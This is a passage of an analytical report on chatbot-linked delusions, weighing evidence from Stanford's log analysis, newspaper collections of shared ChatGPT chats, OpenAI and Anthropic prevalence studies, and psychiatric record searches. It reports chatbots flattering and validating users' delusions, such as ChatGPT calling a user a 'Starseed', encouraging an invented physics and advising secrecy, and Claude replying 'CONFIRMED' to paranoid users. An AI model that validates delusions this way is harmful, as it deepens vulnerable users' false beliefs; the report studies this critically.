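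The statistical model has a baseline for each participant but not for each conversation, so all ten of Daniel's conversations would share one. Adding a baseline for each conversation would reduce the problem but not remove it, since a topic can also appear halfway through a conversation and persist from there.

*Testing Granger Non-Causality in Panels with Cross-Sectional Dependencies* (Minorics, Turkmen and colleagues, 2022) shows that a hidden cause with lasting effects tends to produce links in both directions. It therefore suggests disregarding two-way links when a hidden cause is possible. Sleeplessness can last for days and a topic can last for a whole conversation, so both are causes of this kind. If Mehta and colleagues had followed this advice, they would have had to discard their main finding.

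The rule is too strict to refute them, because it would also discard every real feedback loop, including two people who talk each other into a delusion. But it does show that the two-way pattern supports mutual reinforcement less strongly than it appears to. A one-way link would have been harder to explain by a hidden cause.

The log contains only messages, so the user's belief is hidden. If a chatbot's reply strengthens the belief, and the stronger belief leads to another delusional message, the chatbot has influenced the user. In Elvira's terms, the belief is a hidden mediator. But if the belief grows because the user has not slept, and the user's questions then draw delusional replies from the chatbot, the belief is a hidden common cause. The labels could be identical in both cases. Evidence from outside the log, such as the Danish student's smartwatch data, would help distinguish them.

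### Labels that depend on neighbouring messages

The labelling program was given the three messages before the one it was judging. Suppose a chatbot tells a user that she has been chosen to awaken other machines, and she answers, "Yes, I felt that too." Her answer endorses a delusion, but the same answer would have been harmless if the chatbot had said that she sounded tired. The label on the user's message therefore depends partly on the chatbot's message, and this alone creates a link between them.

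The link is partly real, because agreeing with a delusional claim is a way of endorsing it. But people also agree out of politeness or to keep a conversation going. The program may also misclassify an ambiguous message because the one before it was delusional, which would make the chatbot seem more influential than it was.

A similar problem affects brain recordings, where neighbouring sensors often pick up the same activity. *Validity of time reversal for testing Granger causality* (Winkler, Panknin and colleagues, 2015) explains that two noisy sensors of one signal will help to predict each other's future, because each contains information about the signal that noise has obscured in the other. Two series of error-prone labels for a single delusional conversation could help to predict each other for the same reason.

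One check, studied by Winkler and colleagues, is to repeat the analysis with the order of events reversed. If one series really drives the other, its apparent influence should then shrink or change direction, whereas it should stay the same if both merely reflect the same signals. Mehta and colleagues do not report such a check. It would be only a rough guide here, because Winkler and colleagues proved that it works for one-way influence in a simpler kind of model. Relabelling the user's messages without showing the program the chatbot's messages would also help, although it would miss users who endorsed a delusion by answering only "yes".

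### New chats, old influence

All the running totals reset to zero at the start of each conversation, which happens often because many of the donated conversations were short. If a user ends one chat convinced of a delusion and opens another an hour later with a delusional message, the model attributes that message to the user's baseline, even if the chatbot's earlier replies prompted it. These resets probably cause the model to underestimate how long a chatbot's influence lasts.

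The reset can also make the statistical model assign influence to the wrong side. A user may paste in a persona message that the chatbot wrote in an earlier chat, as Moore and colleagues observed. If the message's delusional claims prompt more of them from the chatbot, the statistical model counts this as the user's influence on the chatbot. ChatGPT's memory can also carry ideas across chats without any visible message.

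Within a conversation, the decay depends on the number of turns and not on elapsed time, so a reply after ten seconds counts the same as a reply after a night's sleep. For someone on the edge of mania, the night's sleep could matter more than anything the chatbot wrote. But some of the logs had no message timestamps, so using real time would have meant leaving out some participants.

### Starting and sustaining a delusion

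The statistical model's most important limit for deciding who led is that it cannot explain how a delusion begins. Every running total stays at zero until one side endorses a delusion, so the model has to assign the first delusional message in every conversation to a baseline whose value it does not explain.

The average chatbot has a 7.1 per cent baseline chance of endorsing a delusion in any given message, compared with 4.8 per cent for the average user. This does not mean that chatbots usually started the delusions, because the baseline applies to every message, including those sent months after a belief had formed, and a longer message has more room for a delusional sentence.

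Mehta and colleagues suggest that people may be powerful "in the moment in instantiating a delusion", and that the chatbot then keeps it going. The estimate behind this suggestion measures how a user's delusional message affects the chatbot's next reply, at any point in a conversation, so it does not show that users tend to start delusions. A user who repeats an idea that the chatbot invented a week earlier counts as much toward the estimate as one who brings a new delusion to the chat.

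*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* simulates users who begin undecided. False certainty became more common among them even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic. The simulation shows that sycophancy could cause a spiral, but not how often it does, because the simulated rates depend on assumptions about the user and the evidence.

The statistical model could miss most of what happened on Allan Brooks's first evening with ChatGPT. His remark about physics was vague but not delusional. Depending on how the labelling program classified ChatGPT's praise of that remark, the model might detect no influence in either direction until Brooks or ChatGPT claimed something plainly impossible.

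## Conversations made public by link, and data nobody volunteered

The logs used in the Stanford analyses came from people whose chatbot use had reportedly harmed them. Shared links provide a different sample, since people create them for many reasons and may not think anything has gone wrong. In 2025, two American newspapers collected tens of thousands of ChatGPT conversations that had become public this way. Other researchers have searched hospital records or a company's own traffic, which doesn't require volunteers.

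### Two newspaper collections

*The Wall Street Journal* published its study in early August 2025. According to Online Journalism Awards' *The Dangerous Consequences of Chatbot Delusions*, *Journal* reporter Sam Schechner heard that a massive number of ChatGPT logs might be publicly indexed online and asked a data reporter, Sam Kessler, to find and collect them. According to Slashdot's *WSJ Finds 'Dozens' of Delusional Claims from AI Chats*, the newspaper searched 96,000 transcripts that users had shared between May 2023 and August 2025, read more than 100 unusually long ones, and found dozens with delusional features.

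In one of them, ChatGPT confirmed that it was in contact with extraterrestrials and called the user a "Starseed" from the planet "Lyra". Landymore's *Leaked Logs Show ChatGPT Coaxing Users Into Psychosis* describes another, in which ChatGPT spent nearly five hours helping a user invent a new physics called "The Orion Equation". When the user wanted a break because they were "going crazy thinking about this", ChatGPT answered that this did not make them crazy, and that some of history's greatest ideas had come from outside academia. It had told Allan Brooks much the same on his first evening. Because no lawyer or support group selected the Orion conversation, the resemblance is useful evidence that Brooks's log was not an isolated case.

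Users created the links themselves, and the reporters picked out the longest conversations to read, so it is inaccurate to call the logs "leaked" and the collection a "random assortment", as Landymore does.

*The Washington Post* followed in November 2025. It downloaded 93,268 shared conversations from the Internet Archive, a non-profit library of saved web pages, using a list compiled by the online research expert Henk van Ess. It analysed 47,000 of them, the mainly English conversations from June 2024 or later. Human readers sorted a random sample of 500 by topic, and AI models sorted a sample of 2,000. According to Slashdot's *Analyzing 47,000 ChatGPT Conversations Shows Echo Chambers, Sensitive Data* (2025), about 10 per cent of the chats appeared to show people discussing their emotions, role-playing or seeking company from the chatbot. In some, ChatGPT endorsed conspiracy theories.

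The *Post* also found that ChatGPT began its answers with "yes", "correct" or something similar nearly 17,500 times, almost ten times as often as with "no" or "wrong". This fits a tendency to agree but is a crude measure of sycophancy, since "yes" is the right answer to a true statement and to many ordinary requests.

The two collections are similar in size and cover much the same period, so many conversations probably appear in both. If so, the newspapers' findings do not independently confirm each other.

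### Sharing by accident

ChatGPT conversations are private unless the user creates a link, but some users who created one may not have known that their chats would be publicly preserved. A person might make a link for one friend, who posts it on a forum, where a web crawler finds it and saves a copy to an archive. That copy may remain even if the user later deletes the conversation.

These accidents make the sample more useful in one respect, because it includes people who would never have sent their logs to a journalist. But these people still chose which conversation to show somebody. A user who thinks ChatGPT has revealed a cosmic identity has a strong reason to share that conversation and little reason to share one in which it advised more sleep. Soelberg's videos reflect the same motive.

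### Why neither study yields a rate

If the *Journal*'s "dozens" means 40 conversations, that is about 40 per cent of those its reporters read, or 0.04 per cent of those they collected. The higher figure is inflated because they read only unusually long conversations, where delusions are probably more common. The lower figure is correct only if none of the roughly 95,900 unread transcripts contained a delusion. Even a correct figure for the whole collection would describe only shared conversations, and nobody knows how much more or less often people share delusional conversations than other ones.

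The *Post*'s random sample of 500 has a margin of error of 4.36 percentage points for estimates about the 47,000 conversations, not about ChatGPT users in general. The sample is also too small to measure something rare. If one conversation in 1,000 were delusional, a random sample of 500 would contain none about 61 per cent of the time.

Neither newspaper could establish a medical outcome from the shared pages alone. The *Journal* wrote that users "appeared to believe" ChatGPT's claims, and a reader can usually tell no more than that. The person from Lyra may have been psychotic, writing a story or testing how far the chatbot would go. A shared conversation usually stops at the point when the user shared it, so it does not show whether the user later dismissed the exchange or went to hospital. It also leaves out any custom instructions.

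### The filters between an episode and a public log

For a log to reach the public through a journalist or researcher, the user usually has to survive, recognise the harm, keep the record, be willing to expose it and find someone who wants to read it. Each of these requirements can cause selection bias, which arises when the cases available for study differ systematically from the rest.

Nobody knows whether the missing logs of users who died make the chatbot's role look larger or smaller than it was. If the most harmful replies contribute to deaths, those logs include the worst evidence against chatbots. But if the people who die were already the most seriously ill, the logs may include many cases in which the chatbot made little difference. When dead users' logs do become public, they are often excerpts chosen for a lawsuit.

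People who donate logs must first recognise that they were harmed, which probably makes the model look more responsible, as in the Stanford survey, but also excludes people whom a chatbot has convinced so thoroughly that they still believe it. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. Most users who had adopted a distorted belief and apparently acted on it expressed continued belief rather than regret. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those in which users had adopted such beliefs received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. If chatbots often convince people this firmly, donated logs could understate the model's role. Shared links largely avoid this problem because people who still believe the chatbot can create them.

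A lost record could make either the user's role or the chatbot's look smaller than it was. One user may delete a conversation out of shame at having pressed the chatbot for a certain answer, and another because the chatbot advised secrecy, as it did with the Danish student. When only part of a record survives, it usually makes the chatbot seem to have led more than it did.

Users are probably more willing to make a conversation public if the model led it, since those who badgered a chatbot into agreeing have more to be embarrassed about.

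Journalists probably add to this bias, because a healthy person whom a chatbot drives to delusion makes a better story than a person with a long psychiatric history who also used one. Published cases also prompt tips about similar ones. The *Journal*'s Julie Jargon learned of the Soelberg case from a Greenwich resident's tip, and her coverage of it prompted another tip that led to the Gavalas case. Psychiatrists may have the opposite bias, since many of their patients were ill before they used a chatbot.

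Modest biases become large when they multiply. If a model-led episode is 1.32 times as likely as a user-led one to pass each of five filters, it is about four times as likely (1.32⁵) to pass all five.

### An invented example with 200 episodes

Suppose 200 people became delusional while using a chatbot, and the model led in 100 of these episodes and the user in the other 100. If 20 per cent of the people in model-led episodes share their logs, and 5 per cent of those in user-led episodes do, the public can read 20 model-led logs and five user-led ones. Model-led episodes then make up 80 per cent of the public logs but only 50 per cent of all episodes.

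Collecting more logs would not help. With 200,000 episodes and the same sharing rates, there would be 25,000 public logs, and 80 per cent of them would still look model-led. A researcher could correct the figure by dividing the odds of 4 to 1 by the ratio of the two sharing rates, but could not work out that ratio from the public logs. The next table shows how the corrected figure changes with the ratio when 80 per cent of public logs are model-led.

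| How likely people are to share a model-led log, compared with a user-led one | True share of model-led episodes |
|---|---|
| Half as likely | 89% |
| Equally likely | 80% |
| 4 times as likely | 50% |
| 16 times as likely | 20% |

Selection affects how common each kind of log is in the sample, but it doesn't change what any log contains. The logs of the 20 people in the example whom the model led are still good evidence that this can happen. The example also assumes that every episode has one leader. Episodes in which the person and the model reinforced each other would have their own sharing rate, which is also unknown.

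### OpenAI's estimate of users in crisis

Companies can count conversations that nobody chose to share. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07 per cent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week, and about 0.01 per cent of messages, show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. Raicu notes in *About Chatbot Psychosis* that the company's chief executive had recently put weekly users at 800 million. If that number and the 0.07 per cent estimate are both right, about 560,000 people a week showed possible signs.

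If the flagged users send as many messages as the average user, the two percentages imply that about one in seven of their messages shows signs of psychosis or mania. If they write more than average, as Brooks did, the proportion is lower.

OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can greatly change such estimates, and that it has to accept some false positives to find a useful share of real cases. If 300 of every million users really showed signs, a system that found 240 of them and wrongly flagged 460 of the other 999,700 would flag 700 people, or 0.07 per cent. It would wrongly flag fewer than one in 2,000 people without signs, yet about two-thirds of the people it flagged would be false positives. Missed cases would lower the estimate. OpenAI does not state how often its system makes either error.

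The estimate also does not separate people who were already ill from those who became ill while using ChatGPT. In any week, some people have psychosis or mania regardless of chatbots, and many of them will write to one. To connect their symptoms to what ChatGPT wrote, a researcher would need to see ChatGPT's earlier replies to the same users, and OpenAI published no analysis of those replies.

OpenAI did report on the replies themselves, estimating that after its latest update 65 per cent fewer responses fell short of its standards in challenging mental health conversations in recent traffic. It gave no absolute rate for that traffic. The rate could have fallen from 60 per cent to 21 or from 6 per cent to 2.1, so readers cannot work out how many people in a possible crisis still received a bad answer.

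The standard involves judgement. Clinicians rating whether ChatGPT's responses were desirable agreed with one another 71 to 77 per cent of the time. A count of bad responses can also miss a harmful pattern. In UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?*, Sarma describes a patient with health anxiety who asks ChatGPT the same question 20 times a day and gets the same reassurance. Each answer is appropriate, but together they may make the anxiety worse.

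OpenAI has an interest in showing that emergencies are rare and that its product is improving. Raicu reports that Steven Adler, who studied Brooks's chats, has warned that AI companies will be "more inclined to publish materials that reflect positively upon the company". The announcement opens by advertising the improvement and gives the estimate of users in crisis further down. Still, a figure that implies half a million people a week is not very flattering, and OpenAI was not obliged to publish it. Outsiders cannot check the figure without access to the messages.

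### Anthropic's study of Claude conversations

Sharma and colleagues studied both what the chatbot did and the state of its users. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025 for "disempowerment", which they define as a conversation leaving a person with false beliefs, or with judgements or actions that do not reflect their own values. One version of Claude discarded conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a more capable version rated the rest on a four-step scale from none to severe.

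The researchers rated a conversation severe for "reality distortion potential" if Claude confirmed delusional beliefs or supplied fabricated information. This occurred in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1,140 of the 1.5 million. Users showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief in 0.048 per cent, or about 720. These 720 may not all be among the 1,140, because the researchers also looked for such signs in conversations rated moderate.

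Many of these beliefs would not count as delusions. The distorted beliefs were most often about another person's state of mind, and a user who wrongly accepts that an ex-partner is a narcissist is not necessarily ill. Other conversations closely resemble the cases described so far. In one group, users began by suspecting that someone was watching them and repeatedly asked for validation with questions such as "am I crazy?" Claude answered with words such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN", and the users' stories grew to include intelligence services and criminal networks.

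In about 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, the dominant pattern was that users sought validation, Claude provided it, and users built on the answer. Claude seldom invented false information outright, and users seldom tested their beliefs against reality. In most of these conversations, the potential for distortion increased as they went on.

These findings are probably the best evidence about the order of events from a sample nobody volunteered. They suggest that users often bring the first suspicion and that user and chatbot then build on it together. But the evidence is indirect. Claude summarised the conversations, software grouped the summaries, and Claude then described each group and classified the descriptions. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions were not always faithful to the conversations.

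They also compared Claude's ratings with human readers' ratings, and more than 95 per cent were within one step. This is a lenient test on a four-step scale. If Claude rated a conversation severe and a person rated it moderate, the two would still count as agreeing, so the true rate of severe cases could differ considerably from 0.076 per cent.

The study examined each conversation separately, which is its most serious limitation for determining what came first. If Claude helped to create a user's conviction one week and the user returned with it the next, the user would appear to have brought it. The study also includes no diagnoses, and its results may not apply to ChatGPT, whose users and replies differ. About 40 per cent of the Claude conversations concerned software development, where such problems are rare, so a chatbot that people use mainly for companionship could have a much higher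 rate.

Sharma and McCain were at Anthropic when they wrote the paper, and they used an Anthropic model to judge conversations with the company's product. Outsiders cannot read those conversations, and Anthropic, like OpenAI, has an interest in a low figure. However, the paper also reports results that are unfavorable to the company. In conversations that users had rated, moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common during 2025. A model of the kind Anthropic uses to score replies during training did not reliably discourage replies with that potential. The researchers published their instructions to the rating model, so other companies could run the same analysis on their own chatbots.

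### Hospital records without transcripts

Researchers in Denmark searched medical notes instead of conversations. Their search covered all 53,974 patients who had at least one contact with the psychiatric services of the Central Denmark Region between September 2022 and June 2025. The patients did not have to volunteer, because the region's legal office had waived the need for consent.

The researchers searched more than 10.7 million notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 variations and misspellings that ChatGPT had suggested. They found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two researchers read these independently, discussed any disagreements, and concluded that the notes on 38 patients were compatible with harm from chatbot use. Delusions were the main problem in 11 of the 38, suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six, and eating disorders in five. The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots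 in ways that seemed constructive, for example to relieve loneliness.

A case could enter this count only if the patient mentioned a chatbot and a clinician wrote it down, and staff did not ask about chatbots systematically. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard, who led the study, calls the 38 patients "the tip of the iceberg". That is plausible, since a patient who is hiding a delusion may hide the conversations too. But the 38 may also include patients whose illness would have taken the same course without a chatbot. Østergaard acknowledges that the study does not establish causation and that growing awareness among staff probably explains part of the rise in such notes.

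The study had no external funding, and a chatbot company's commercial interest did not influence the count. Østergaard had warned of chatbot-related delusions in 2023 and so had a hypothesis to defend, but was not one of the two readers. The larger problem is that clinicians who mention ChatGPT seldom record whether the patient or the chatbot raised an idea first, and the researchers could not check this without the transcripts.

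The American record search by Bergson and colleagues identified 28 patients whose psychosis was linked to chatbot use and 28 others who had delusions about AI but showed no evidence of having used generative AI, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). A delusion about AI is therefore not enough to show that a chatbot contributed to it. In the first group, 61 per cent were in their first episode of psychosis, compared with 29 per cent in the second. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, thinks people in the early stages are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them. If she is right, the illness leads them to the chatbot, which may then make it worse.

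Of the 28 chatbot-linked cases, 24 (86 per cent) came after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, a period that made up about 57 per cent of the study. The researchers point to GPT-4o's sycophancy, but more people were also using chatbots by then, and more clinicians knew to ask about them.

Three of the rates from these studies are almost identical, which is a coincidence, because they measure different things.

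| Source | What it counted | Rate | Who or what judged | Evidence about order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Weekly users with possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | OpenAI's detection system | None published |
| Sharma and colleagues | Conversations in which Claude confirmed delusions or fabricated information | 0.076% | Claude | Within single conversations |
| Aarhus University | Psychiatric patients with possible harm of any kind from chatbots | 0.07% | Two researchers reading notes | Only what clinicians wrote down |
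| Psychiatric News | Mental health patients with psychosis linked to chatbot use | 0.013% | Researchers using a scale without clinical validation | Only what clinicians wrote down |

If the Danish count included only the 11 patients whose main problem was delusions, its rate would be 0.02 per cent, much closer to the American one.

### Linking logs to treatment records

The planned UCSF and Stanford study would combine the two kinds of evidence that appear separately in these sources. When López González described it in January 2026, the researchers intended to start later that year. By the magazine's Fall 2026 issue, Sarma's team was inviting patients at UCSF's psychiatry and behavioural health clinics to send in their chatbot logs. Sarma described what the team hoped to learn but had no findings yet.

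The team wants to know whether people write differently when they are depressed, manic or psychotic, and whether they write more or less. If such markers exist, they could help date the start of an illness within a log and show whether it began before the chatbot first endorsed a delusion. Treatment records could supply further dates, such as a change of medication or a first report of poor sleep. Sarma also hopes the markers could warn of an acute crisis, so that companies could restrict access or, for children, alert parents.

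The patients must still agree to take part and have kept their logs, so some of the filters remain. But the clinics, unlike a newspaper with a collection of links, have records of the patients who decline. With suitable permission, the researchers could compare the diagnoses and earlier illnesses of patients who shared their logs and patients who did not. They could also compare patients who became delusional with patients who used chatbots just as heavily but did not, a group missing from the nineteen donated logs.
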